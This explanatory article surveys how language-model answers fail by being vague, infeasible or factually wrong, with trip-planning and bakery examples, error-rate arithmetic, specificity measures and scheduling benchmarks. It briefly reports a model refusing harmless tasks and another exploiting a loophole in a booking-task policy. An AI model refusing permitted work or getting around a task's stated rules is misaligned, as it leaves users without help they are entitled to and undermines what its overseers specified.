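# Vague, infeasible and factually wrong answers from large language models

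## Three ways an answer can fail

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to look up facts, plan trips and propose experiments, and the answers go wrong in three common ways. A vague answer contains too little detail to be useful. An infeasible answer proposes something nobody can carry out. A factually wrong answer contains a false statement. Each needs its own definition because each calls for a different check, and an answer can have one fault without the others.

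A model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is often a word or part of one). Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The developer first trains the model to predict a huge body of existing text. People or programs then score answers the model produces, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Newer models also learn in this way to reason at length before replying, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. (A system card is the testing report that a developer publishes with a model.) OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a system in which a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model took the harder ones. Many assistants can also search the web and work from the pages they find. None of this guarantees that the finished answer is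 checked against the facts or against what the reader asked for.

### A weekend in Lisbon

Suppose two people will be in Lisbon from Saturday morning until their train leaves at 14:00 on Sunday. They have 300 euros for everything, including a bed for the night, and they want to see the tile museum. They ask a model for a plan. (The prices and opening hours here are invented.)

One possible reply is that they should stay somewhere central, wander through the old districts, try the local food, visit the museum when it suits them and save money by taking the tram. Nothing in it is false or infeasible, but it brings the couple no closer to a plan. It lacks specificity, which is how far a statement narrows down the possibilities. Naming a guesthouse leaves one place to stay, far fewer than the hundreds of hotels that are "somewhere central". An answer is vague when it is both less specific than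 the reader needs and less specific than the question allows. The same reply would be specific enough for someone who only wondered whether Lisbon suits a short break. If the couple asked for the temperature on a Saturday ten months away, a range would not be vague, because nobody could offer anything more precise.

An answer can be hedged, or worded to signal doubt, without being vague. "The room will probably cost 95 euros" is hedged but specific. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and had another model label the failures. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Only 4% of all wrong answers avoided committing to anything definite, and those that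 expressed doubt usually still gave a definite answer. The study cannot show whether doubt is a sign of error, because nobody labelled the correct answers.

A detailed reply might list a room for 140 euros, a dinner with live fado for 110, lunches and coffee for 50, museum and castle tickets for 40, and trams for 20. Every price is right, but the total is 360 euros, which is 60 over the budget. The budget is a hard constraint, a condition that a plan must meet to count as a solution. A plan is feasible when it meets every hard constraint, so this one is infeasible. Where no list of constraints exists, as with a research proposal, an answer is feasible if someone could carry it out with the means available.

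A different reply gives a plan that costs 280 euros, puts the museum on Saturday and leaves time for everything. The plan includes a stop at the ruined Carmo convent, with a note that the great earthquake brought down its roof in 1775. The earthquake struck in 1755. This is a factual error, a statement about the world that the best available evidence contradicts. The couple can still follow the plan exactly and have a good weekend, because nothing in it depends on the date of the earthquake.

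Some mistakes make an answer both factually wrong and infeasible. Suppose a plan puts the museum at 10:00 on Sunday because "the museum opens at 10:00", but on Sundays it opens at 14:00, just as the train leaves. A fact-checker would record one factual error and a person checking the schedule would record one infeasible plan, so adding the two tallies would count the same mistake twice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1635* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a couple used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike on Mount Misen in Japan. ChatGPT gave 5:30 pm as the time of the last ropeway down, but the service had already closed when they reached the summit, and they were stranded.

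Under the rules of some tests, an invented fact also makes a plan infeasible. TravelPlanner, a widely used test of 1,225 trip requests, comes with its own database of places. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) explains that a plan automatically fails the hard constraints if it contains information that is not in that database. A plan with an invented hotel therefore counts as infeasible, even if it fits the budget.

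A model can have the correct facts and still fail to fit them into a feasible plan, so it would be a mistake to attribute infeasible plans mostly to factual errors. *WorldTravel* (2026), a test of itineraries in five European cities, gave models all the correct entry slots, opening hours, visit lengths and travel times for the 30 tasks with the most interlocking appointments. GPT-5.2, the best model in that test though since superseded, produced a feasible plan for 11 of the 30, the same number as when it was not given this information.

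A vague answer can also be infeasible or factually wrong. A reply that recommends "any of the luxury hotels by the river" is both vague and infeasible if those hotels exceed the user's budget.

### Refusals, clumsy answers and second-best plans

A model abstains when it declines to plan the trip or replies that it does not know the museum's Sunday hours. An abstention may be unhelpful, but it contains no claim about the museum that could be false and no plan that could fail. Kelly and colleagues counted abstentions separately from wrong answers. Of 5,823 failed attempts across 18 models, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% hit the length limit before reaching an answer. A handful were technical faults. The small categories can still matter for a particular model. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, all at harmless tasks, and these refusals alone lowered its main reliability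 score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

Poor style is also a separate problem, since a plan can be wordy, badly laid out and too cheerful but still specific, feasible and true. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a model to sort about 7,000 failed answers, drawn from 83 models and 35 sets of test questions, into 17 types of error. These included factual errors, formatting errors and inappropriate refusals. "Missing required element" was the second most common type, and factual error was the eleventh. This ranking suggests, but does not show, that vague answers outnumber false ones, because "missing required element" covers both answers that leave out requested details, which are often vague, and answers that ignore a stated constraint, which are often infeasible. The method also records only the first major error in each answer, so it would put the Sunday museum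 plan in a single category. The models include old ones such as GPT-4o, and the tests were largely exam-style questions, code and tables.

A plan can also be feasible without being the best one available. If the couple pay 95 euros for a room when an equally good one next door costs 80, they are still within budget, but they could have had a better plan. *WorldTravel* measures this with soft constraints, such as choosing a family ticket over three single ones or picking the hotel that fits the traveller's preferences. It scores them only for plans that meet every hard constraint. Which constraints are hard depends on the task. Ticket prices are a soft constraint in *WorldTravel*, but the Lisbon couple's 300-euro budget is a hard one because they have no more to spend. *TravelEval* (2026) also scores constraints and quality separately. One baseline method did better on travellers' preferences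 and another on practical feasibility, and current models had difficulty achieving both.

### How people and programs check an answer

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides the methods of checking into code, people and models.

Checking by code means comparing the answer with a stored reference answer, or running a program (a verifier) that tests it against the constraints. For the Lisbon plan, a few lines of code can add up the prices, compare the total with 300 and look up the museum in a table of opening hours. This is fast and cheap, and it gives the same result every time, but it rejects good answers that its author did not foresee. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better.

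A human rater can judge things that are hard to write down as rules, such as whether "somewhere central" is enough for this couple. Anthropic treats expert judgement as the gold standard, though it is slow and expensive. It also says that two experts working separately on a well-designed task should reach the same verdict, because otherwise part of the score is noise.

The third option is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. It can grade free text and handle thousands of answers, but its verdicts can vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against human grades. OpenAI's August 2026 system card, *GPT-5.6*, describes a judge with web access that looks for factual errors in each response. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* used the same kind of check and warned that the models used to detect errors "may make errors themselves".

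In practice, evaluators combine these methods. Kelly and colleagues gave their model judge a reference answer or marking guide for every question, which makes errors much less likely than if the judge had to work out the correct answer alone. When a second model reviewed the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct or defensible.

### Why a rate needs its denominator

Suppose a tester sends a model 25 requests about Lisbon, four times each. The model abstains in 20 of the 100 replies. The other 80 each contain ten atomic claims (short statements that each hold one piece of information), so the tester has 800 claims to check. The tester finds 24 false claims, which appear in 16 replies to 10 different requests.

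| What the tester counts | Sum | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, per claim | 24 of 800 | 3% |
| Replies with a false claim, per reply | 16 of 100 | 16% |
| Replies with a false claim, per answer attempted | 16 of 80 | 20% |
| Requests that drew at least one such reply, per task | 10 of 25 | 40% |

The model's developer could advertise 3% and a critic could complain of 40%, and both figures would be correct. Published figures differ in this way, and several are called the "hallucination rate".

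The most common mismatch is between error rates per claim and per response. For a sample of real ChatGPT traffic in 2025, with browsing switched on, OpenAI reported that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect and that 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-5 with reasoning, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. A typical GPT-5 response in the sample held about seven and a half claims, so if errors fell at random, about 29% of responses should have contained one. The reported figure is probably much lower because it includes only responses with major errors, and errors may also cluster in a few bad responses. The size of an improvement can also depend on which rate is used. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than with GPT-5.2, while whole responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error.

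Error rates also depend on how abstentions are counted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Across all questions, o4-mini made almost three times as many errors. The gap is much smaller among attempted answers, where the error rates are 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 76% for o4-mini. The rate across all questions is the better guide to how many false answers a user will meet. For someone who already has an answer, the rate among attempted answers is more relevant because it estimates the chance that the answer is wrong.

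*MonitrLLM* (2026) examined 194 conversations and found failures in 45, of which 7 involved factual errors. Factual errors therefore occurred in 15.6% of the failures but only 3.6% of all the conversations. The true number is probably higher, because users did not always notice the errors.

Plans are often scored either by the share of constraints they meet or by whether they meet all of them. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner (2026)* reports a run on TravelPlanner in which the plans met 88.9% of the commonsense constraints (unstated requirements, such as a sensible route), but only 35% of the plans met all of them. TravelPlanner has eight such constraints, and eight independent conditions with an 88.9% chance each would all hold about 39% of the time. *WorldTravel* reports that GPT-5.2, working from text, produced feasible plans for 32.67% of tasks (49 of 150) and met 85.34% of the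 soft constraints on average. That average covers only the 49 feasible plans.

The same arithmetic applies when a model has to succeed repeatedly. Anthropic points out that a model that succeeds on 75% of tries will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Kelly and colleagues measured this on current models by grouping their questions into families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model had to answer each variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%, so the gap between the two models grew from under seven percentage points to 29.

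Finally, a measured error rate depends on which questions the test includes. OpenAI's August system card uses test prompts that are especially likely to produce errors, including conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on flagged conversations and warned that error rates on these should be much higher than in ordinary use.

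## Vague answers: what they are, how they are measured and where they occur

Vagueness is harder to check than a wrong date or a plan that exceeds its budget, because the checker must judge what the reader needed and how much more specific an answer the question allowed. Vagueness is also easy to confuse with other features of an answer that need a different correction or none.

### Features that resemble vagueness

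The examples below come from imagined replies to the couple planning their weekend in Lisbon.

| Feature | Example | What is going on |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Your tram pass is valid until Sunday." | There are two distinct meanings, since the pass may or may not cover Sunday itself |
| Borderline term | "Look for the tall building." | No exact height separates tall buildings from the rest |
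| Generality | "The tile museum is in Portugal." | The statement is true and clear, but it leaves a whole country to search |
| Hedging | "The museum probably opens at ten." | The time is definite and the wording signals doubt |
| Evasion | Asked whether the area is safe at night: "Every traveller sees safety differently." | The reply contains no answer to the question |
| Omission | A full timetable with no mention that the museum requires advance booking | One item is missing from an otherwise specific plan |

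Philosophers mostly use "vagueness" for terms that have borderline cases. A 40-storey building is tall and a bungalow is not, but there may be no fact about whether a nine-storey building is tall. In the everyday sense used here, an answer can contain such a term without being vague. For example, "the tall building on the square" identifies a hotel if every other building on the square has two floors.

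Generality is closer to vagueness, but a general answer can be all the reader needs. For example, "The tile museum is in Portugal" is enough for someone sorting museums by country. An evasive answer can be very specific, such as a reply to the question about safety that lists the addresses of three police stations without answering it.

Omission is the hardest of these to distinguish from vagueness. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) separates the two by the kind of question. Asked where Barack Obama was born, a model can correctly answer the United States, Honolulu or the Kapiolani Medical Center, which differ in specificity. Asked which awards he has received, it can name three and leave out the rest. Each award it names may be fully specific, so the list is incomplete but not vague. On QAMPARI, a test whose questions each have a list of answers, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from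 2024, produced only 8.9% of the correct items, and most of the items it did produce were wrong.

### When a general answer is the right one

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described norms that people expect each other to follow in conversation. Two of them are to be as informative as the conversation requires (the maxim of quantity) and to assert only what you have grounds for (the maxim of quality). These conflict when the listener needs a detail that the speaker does not have.

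*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) applies this idea to language models. One of its examples is Allan Peiper, a racing cyclist born in the Australian state of Victoria. A speaker who has gathered that Peiper is Australian, but knows nothing else about his birth, can retreat to "he was born in Australia", which is less informative but avoids a guess.

A general answer is therefore a fault when the speaker had grounds for a more specific one that the listener needed, but not when the extra detail would be a guess or of no use to the listener. "Australia" may still be a vague answer for a biographer who needs the town, but naming a town at random would be worse. A speaker who doesn't know the town can say so, and the biographer can then look for it in a register. Leaving out the town is harder to excuse in a model that can search the web, because it could have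 looked the town up.

How sure a model should be before it gives a specific answer depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The scoring rule that Cohen and colleagues used to train models makes this explicit. They arrange the correct answers to a question in levels, with the most specific at level 1, and a correct answer at level j earns 1/√j points. If the question is where Obama was born, the hospital earns 1 point, Honolulu 0.71 and the United States 0.58. Abstaining earns nothing, and a false answer loses a point.

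Suppose a model is certain of the country and has a probability p of being right about the hospital. Naming the hospital earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points. This is more than the 0.58 points for naming the country only if p is above 0.79. If a false answer lost three points instead of one, the threshold would rise to 0.89. Someone playing a quiz can accept a lower threshold than someone choosing a dose of medicine.

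Models do not reliably give a general answer when they lack the specific one. Srinivas and colleagues took about 4,500 facts, such as birthplaces and company headquarters, and replaced the real names with invented ones of a similar background. They then trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Pythia, a family of open models. For the versions with more than two billion parameters, the classifier could typically rank a real name above an invented one more than 90% of the time, so the activations carried information about which names were familiar. The models still overwhelmingly favoured specific completions for the invented names, even when a correct general one was available.

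Pythia dates from 2023 and its developers trained it only to predict text, so this is weak evidence about current assistants. But the newer results from Kelly and colleagues are consistent with it, since recent models were rarely noncommittal when they were wrong.

### Putting a number on specificity

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, needed to know how much information survives when a model swaps doubtful details for general claims. Their measure depends on how many things a claim could be true of. Let E be the set of all entities of some type, such as people, and let E_c be the members of that set that fit the claim c. Writing |E| for the number of members, the information in the claim is

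I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| / log|E|

The logarithms come from information theory. If every member of a set is equally likely to be the right one, the uncertainty about which it is (the entropy) is the logarithm of the set's size. In base 2, this is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find that member if each question halves the remaining candidates. The formula gives the share of those questions that are no longer needed once the claim is known. The base cancels, so it doesn't affect the result.

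The claim that Alan Turing was born in London scores 0.39. When Goren and colleagues queried Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, it listed 12,352,844 people, so finding one of them takes about 23.6 yes-or-no questions. It listed 20,313 people born in London, and finding one of those takes about 14.3. The claim therefore reduces the number of questions needed by 9.2, which is 0.39 of the original 23.6. "Born in England" scores 0.28 because it fits 135,340 people, which leaves about 17.0 questions. A claim that fits only one person scores 1, and "Turing was a person" scores 0.

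The formula assumes that every person in the database is equally likely, which Goren and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. For example, a reader who already knows that Turing was English, and assumes he was born in England, learns almost nothing from "born in England", but the claim still scores 0.28.

A more practical problem is that the counts are incomplete. More than 20,313 babies are born in London in a single year, so Wikidata covers only a small fraction of the people who fit the claim. This has a limited effect on the score because Wikidata also leaves out most people born elsewhere, and the logarithm shrinks the remaining difference. If five million of the eight billion people now alive were born in London (a rough guess), the score would be 0.32 instead of 0.39.

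Goren and colleagues checked the counts more systematically. They had an AI agent with web access, running GPT-6 Astra, estimate the real numbers behind 500 claims, and one person did the same for 100 of them. The score from Wikidata was within 0.05 of the agent's in 253 of the 500 cases and within 0.05 of the person's in 50 of the 100. The average gap was 0.135 for the agent and 0.113 for the person. The scores for London and England are about 0.12 apart, so a typical error is about as large as the difference between a city and its country, though errors in two such closely related claims may partly cancel. The agent and the person were within 0.05 of each other in all 100 cases. This suggests that the errors come mostly from Wikidata's coverage and that counting is workable when the counts are good.

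Even perfect counts would not show whether a detail is useful. "The guesthouse has a green door" may rule out more guesthouses than "the guesthouse costs less than 100 euros" and so score higher, although only the price helps the couple in Lisbon decide.

Advice is harder to score because there is usually no clearly defined set to count. Suppose a model tells a student to "revise the introduction". E would naturally be all the changes the student could make to the essay, and E_c the changes that follow the advice. Nobody can list these changes, and the totals depend on whether rewriting a paragraph counts as one change or twenty.

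We can still use the underlying idea to rank some pieces of advice by how specific they are. "Put the research question in the first sentence of the introduction" is more specific than "revise the introduction", however we count edits, because every edit that follows the first also follows the second, and many other edits follow only the second. But we can't use this reasoning to decide whether the advice about the research question is more specific than "add a source for the unemployment figure", because an edit can follow either one without following the other.

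Advice is an exception when the options form a fixed list. If Lisbon had 400 places to stay, 150 of them central, "somewhere central" would score 0.16. "A central guesthouse under 100 euros" would score 0.70 if six places fitted, and a named guesthouse would score 1. Most medical or legal advice has no such list, and Goren and colleagues say that these fields need their own measures.

### How people and model judges rate specificity

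When counting fails, evaluators ask a person or a model to judge the answer. The simplest method is a binary label. Srinivas and colleagues had a model, DeepSeek-R1, label each completion as specific if it named a particular thing ("Victoria") and generic if it gave only a category ("a region in Australia"). The model matched human annotators on 87.4% of these labels and on 94.1% of the labels for whether the completion was true. So even on completions this short, the model and the annotators disagreed about specificity roughly twice as often as about truth.

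Longer answers need a more detailed scheme. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) presents one for questions about natural hazards in the United States. Its 1,412 questions, generated from templates, cover 40 professions and seven hazards. For example, a question might ask what a transportation planner should do to protect bridges from coastal flooding over the next ten years. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, neither a current model, answered each question using five retrieved research abstracts.

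To score an answer, a model first splits it into atomic claims. Three model judges then check each claim for four details: hazard, location, timeline and intensity. They label a detail "yes" if the claim mentions it and the retrieved abstracts support it, "no" if the claim mentions it but the abstracts do not support it, and "n/a" if the claim does not mention it. Using the majority labels, the score for each detail is the share of "yes" among the "yes" and "no" labels. The final score is an average of the four, weighted 60% for hazard, 20% for location, and 10% each for timeline and intensity.

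Because of the "n/a" rule, the score in effect measures how well the sources support whatever details an answer contains, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to detect vague answers. An answer that names the hazard correctly throughout but never gives a place, a period or a strength scores 100%, because the three missing details drop out of the average. An answer that gives all four details scores 90% if the abstracts support everything except half of the locations, although it tells the planner far more. The hazard also carries the largest weight, but the question has normally already named it, so repeating it doesn't make the answer more specific.

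Wizwand's online results table, *RAG Question Answering on SCORE domain-specific hazard response dataset (test)*, gives the mean specificity scores on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4o's answers averaged 61 when GPT-4o was the judge and 58 when the judge was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Gemini's answers averaged 55 and 45 with the same judges. Changing the judge moved Gemini's score by ten points, more than the six-point gap between the two models under the GPT-4o judge. Shomee and colleagues found that specificity scores also varied a lot within each model, more than scores on their other measures. GPT-4o often gave highly detailed answers but occasionally gave much less precise ones.

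Another part of SCORE is arguably a better test for generic answers. Shomee and colleagues changed the hazard or the place in a question and measured how similar the new answer was to the old one. If advice about wildfires in San Diego barely changes when the question is about hurricanes in Miami, it was probably generic. Wizwand lists a similarity of 87 out of 100 for Gemini's answers and 60 for GPT-4o's when GPT-4o was the evaluator. Shomee and colleagues take the higher similarity as a likely sign that Gemini's answers were more generic. When Qwen3-8B was the evaluator, however, both models scored 66.

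Ten people also labelled a sample of 50 answers, with two people rating each answer. The table shows how often they agreed with each other and with the model judges. Kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Detail | Two people agreed | Kappa | Person and GPT-4o agreed | Person and Qwen3-8B agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
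| Hazard | 92% | 0.67 | 88% | 88% |
| Location | 86% | 0.68 | 77% | 73% |
| Intensity | 78% | 0.46 | 75% | 59% |
| Timeline | 52% | 0.26 | 45% | 40% |

In a sample this small, one disagreement between two people moves a figure by two percentage points, but the gap between hazard and timeline is far larger. One answer predicted impacts over the "next 30–50 years", a range that did not appear in the abstracts. The human annotators marked the timeline "yes" because the answer gave one. GPT-4o judged the wording too vague to count as a timeline and marked it "n/a", while Qwen3-8B marked it "no" because the abstracts did not support it. All three labels are defensible, so the disagreement would remain even with a better judge unless the instructions defined what counts as a timeline.

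### Are model-written reviews generic?

Peer review allows a direct comparison of people and models because both can review the same paper. A common complaint is that the models' comments would fit almost any paper. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) supports this for ChatGPT-4o and Gemini. Their reports focused on general qualities such as clarity and sound methods, while the human reviewers more often raised concrete issues and field-specific points. The models' reports also frequently used stock grades such as "world-leading", which did not appear in the human reports. The comparison was qualitative, so it does not measure how often the models' comments are vague.

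A later comparison found large differences between models in how detailed their peer reviews were. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL review 50 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. It scored the reviews with Granuscore, an automatic measure on which a lower number means finer detail. For the ICLR papers, human reviews averaged 68.4, GPT-5's 60.7, Llama's 70.1 and Qwen's 70.0. For the journal papers, human reviews averaged 65.5, GPT-5's 61.5, Llama's 73.0 and Qwen's 67.9.

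GPT-5's reviews were therefore more fine-grained than the human ones at both venues, and the two open models' reviews were coarser. Human scores for ICLR papers had a standard deviation of 4.7, so Llama and Qwen scored well within the usual human range there, while GPT-5 scored more than one and a half standard deviations below the human average. Llama's gap from the human average was much larger for the journal papers than for the ICLR papers.

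Other counts from the same study fit this ranking, at least for Llama. GPT-5 referred to specific figures, tables and sections more often than the human reviewers did, and Llama rarely referred to any. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of Llama's 50 ICLR reviews, 21 of Qwen's, 16 of GPT-5's and 44 of the 192 human ones. Length may matter too, because GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words and the human ones 454. The longer reviews give authors more detail but also far more to read and check. Fichtl and colleagues did not ask authors or reviewers to rate how specific the reviews were, and a detailed comment is not necessarily correct or useful.

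In *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people with reviewing experience picked the most specific of four reviews for each of 40 machine-learning papers. A human wrote one review, and a model wrote the other three from different prompts: a plain prompt, a revised prompt that led the model through the assessment in steps, and the revised prompt with retrieved examples of human reviews. The readers most often chose the review from the revised prompt without the examples, but they judged the human reviews to be the most faithful to the paper.

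The models in that study (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) were older than GPT-5, so some of the blandness of earlier model reviews probably came from the prompts. This is supported by an automatic score for references to the paper's own content, which averaged 15.0 with the plain prompt and 41.8 with the revised one. The score rose to 47.4 when Chen and colleagues kept only the instructions on how to structure the assessment, and fell to 7.2 when they kept only the instructions to write like a human reviewer. A separate score for how well evidence supported the reviews' claims ranked the four prompts in the opposite order, from 0.77 with the style instructions alone to 0.50 with the structure instructions alone. The more specific reviews were therefore less well supported, although the scores varied widely from review to review.

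Comparable rates of vagueness are scarce even for peer reviews. Fichtl and colleagues report averages on an automatic scale, and Chen and colleagues report which of four reviews readers preferred, which doesn't show whether a review was specific enough to help. Neither study gives the share of reviews, or of single comments, that were too general for the author to act on. SCORE comes closer to policy advice, but it does not penalize answers for leaving out details. To get a usable rate, researchers would have to ask the people who receive the advice whether they could tell from each comment what to do next. They would need to ask separately in each field, since an author revising a paper and a patient taking a medicine need different amounts of detail.

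## Infeasible plans when a program can check the constraints

When a task lists its constraints, a program can test a plan against each of them without anyone having to judge what the reader needed. The plans that meet every hard constraint form the feasible set. A model's feasibility rate is the share of its proposed plans that are in that set.

Feasible plans can still differ in cost, length or profit. The optimality gap measures how far a feasible plan falls short of the best one. If f(x) is the cost of plan x, and x* is the cheapest feasible plan, then

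gap(x) = (f(x) − f(x*)) / |f(x*)|

For a quantity that should be large, such as profit, the sign is reversed. The gap is only meaningful for feasible plans, since an infeasible plan can score better than the best feasible one by ignoring a constraint.

### A baking schedule that runs ten minutes late

Suppose a bakery has three orders to fill and has one mixer and one oven, each of which can handle one order at a time. Work starts at 9:00, and customers will collect all the orders at 12:00. The bread needs 40 minutes in the mixer and 60 in the oven, the cake needs 30 and 50, and the rolls need 10 and 40. The baker wants to finish as early as possible.

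A model might start with the bread because it takes longest, and then keep the mixer busy until everything is mixed.

| Order | Mixer | Oven |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 9:00–9:40 | 9:40–10:40 |
| Cake | 9:40–10:10 | 10:40–11:30 |
| Rolls | 10:10–10:20 | 11:30–12:10 |

Each step looks sensible. A verifier would confirm that all three orders appear with the right durations, that neither machine handles two orders at once, and that no order goes into the oven before it is mixed. It would then compare the last finishing time with the deadline and report that the rolls are ten minutes late, and this one violation makes the whole schedule infeasible.

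The first row causes the breach in the last row. Baking takes 150 minutes in total, so the oven can stand idle for at most 30 of the 180 minutes available. Starting with the bread leaves it idle for 40 minutes. Starting with the cake leaves it idle for 30, and everything is ready at exactly 12:00. Starting with the rolls leaves it idle for only 10, and everything is ready at 11:40, the earliest possible time. The best schedule therefore takes 160 minutes and the cake-first schedule takes 180, a gap of 20/160, or 12.5%.

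### Business problems with a known best answer

In February 2026, *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues) tested six models on 200 problems of this general kind. The prompt stated all the constraints in ordinary language. The model had to write the solution in one reply, without feedback or a solver (a program that searches for the best solution). The commercial solver Gurobi had already found the best solution to each problem and proved that no better one exists.

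The verifier rejects unreadable answers and invented names, checks every constraint, and recalculates the cost from the model's decisions. It ignores the total given in the model's answer, which can be wrong. GPT-5.2-pro's total was wrong on 22 of the 200 tasks, with a median error of 13.7%.

GPT-5.2-pro had the highest feasibility rate, at 65.0%, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at 64.0%. The other four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro Preview) scored between 44.5% and 50.5%. Replies with no readable solution counted as infeasible. Claude Opus 4.6 had 13 of these, probably because its reasoning used up the output limit.

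The feasible solutions were usually good. GPT-5.2-pro's had an average objective quality (100% minus the gap) of 95.2%. Tso and colleagues conclude that feasibility was the bottleneck, not optimisation. This makes sense for most practical purposes, because a company can use a plan that costs 5% too much but not one that sends a warehouse more goods than it can hold.

The conclusion depends on accepting 95% as good enough. If only solutions within 0.1% of the best one count, GPT-5.2-pro succeeded on 61 tasks, gave an infeasible answer on 70, and gave a feasible answer that fell short on 69. Tso and colleagues point out that reaching 90 to 95% of the optimum is often straightforward once a feasible solution exists. The average quality also leaves out tasks for which the model found no feasible solution, which are probably the harder ones.

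Feasibility rates differed greatly between areas. The table shows the six models' average rate, with 20 tasks per area, and the median gap among their feasible solutions.

| Area | What the model decides | Feasible | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | Which sites to open and whom they serve | 85.0% | 9.41% |
| Production mix | How much of each product to make | 83.3% | 0.03% |
| Order fulfilment | Which source supplies each order | 79.2% | 1.16% |
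| Job-shop scheduling | When each machine handles each job | 76.7% | 1.32% |
| Shift scheduling | Who works which shift | 70.8% | 0.00% |
| Portfolio | How to divide money among assets | 66.7% | 1.11% |
| Vehicle routing | Which route each vehicle takes | 41.7% | 9.85% |
| Bin packing | Which item goes in which bin | 26.7% | 0.00% |
| Project planning | When each task starts and ends | 8.3% | 4.35% |
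| Crew assignment | How many hours each worker spends on each task | 0.8% | 7.04% |

The limits on a production plan are relatively independent, so a model can handle them more or less separately. In crew assignment, however, every hour given to a worker affects whether the task has enough hours, whether the worker is qualified and whether the workload is balanced. Only one of the 120 crew assignment answers was feasible.

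In facility location, a high feasibility rate did not mean good solutions. GPT-5.2-pro produced a feasible answer for all 20 tasks, but none of the six models ever came within 0.1% of the optimum. A model can satisfy the constraints by opening cheap sites and assigning nearby customers to them, but finding the best solution requires weighing fixed costs against running costs and capacity.

Some of the lowest feasibility rates may be due more to misread instructions than to difficult searches. In project planning, all six models made tasks too short on nearly every problem. Tso and colleagues attribute this to the models systematically misreading how durations work, but an unclear convention for end dates could produce the same pattern. A three-week task that starts in week 1 ends in week 3 if "end" means the last week of work, but in week 4 if it means the first free week. In bin packing,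 the most common violation was naming a bin that did not exist, such as "b2-1". GPT-5.2-pro's feasibility rate would have been 80.6% instead of 65.0% without project planning and crew assignment, so the overall rate depends heavily on which areas the test includes.

### Writing the schedule or writing code to find it

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, August 2026) reports results for 13 models. Its 1,132 problems come from established scheduling libraries and competitions and are reworded in ordinary language. In the main test, the models were instructed to write out the schedule directly, without using tools or code. GPT-5.5 had the highest feasibility rate, 55.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 29.5%. GPT-5.5's rate ranged from 4.8% to 98.1% across problem families.

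| Family | Problems | GPT-5.5 feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Job-shop scheduling | 262 | 98.1% |
| Nurse rostering, one week | 80 | 91.2% |
| Nurse rostering, four weeks | 69 | 63.8% |
| Projects with a choice of method for each activity | 300 | 56.7% |
| Projects with one method for each activity | 400 | 22.0% |
| University timetabling | 21 | 4.8% |

The timetabling figure is a single success in 21 attempts, so it is much less certain than the job-shop figure.

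The job-shop problems resemble the bakery, but with more machines and no deadline. Without a deadline, running the jobs one step at a time always gives a feasible schedule. The same is true of the projects with one method for each activity, yet GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for only 22.0% of them. It probably lost track of resources or the required order while trying to run activities in parallel to save time. Its success rate fell from 57% on projects with about 30 activities to 23% with about 60 and 4% with 90 or more.

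Feasible schedules were also less consistently good than in *ConstraintBench*. GPT-5.5's feasible schedules had a median gap of 10.5% from the best known ones but a mean gap of 740.6%, so a minority were many times worse than the best known.

These figures all come from schedules the model wrote directly. In a separate experiment, Sharma and Sharma had nine models write solver code, then ran the code and checked the resulting schedules. GPT-5.5 was not among the nine. The table compares the two methods on the same 470 problems.

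| Model | Schedule written directly | Schedule from the model's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.1% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.7% | 14.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.2% | 0.6% |

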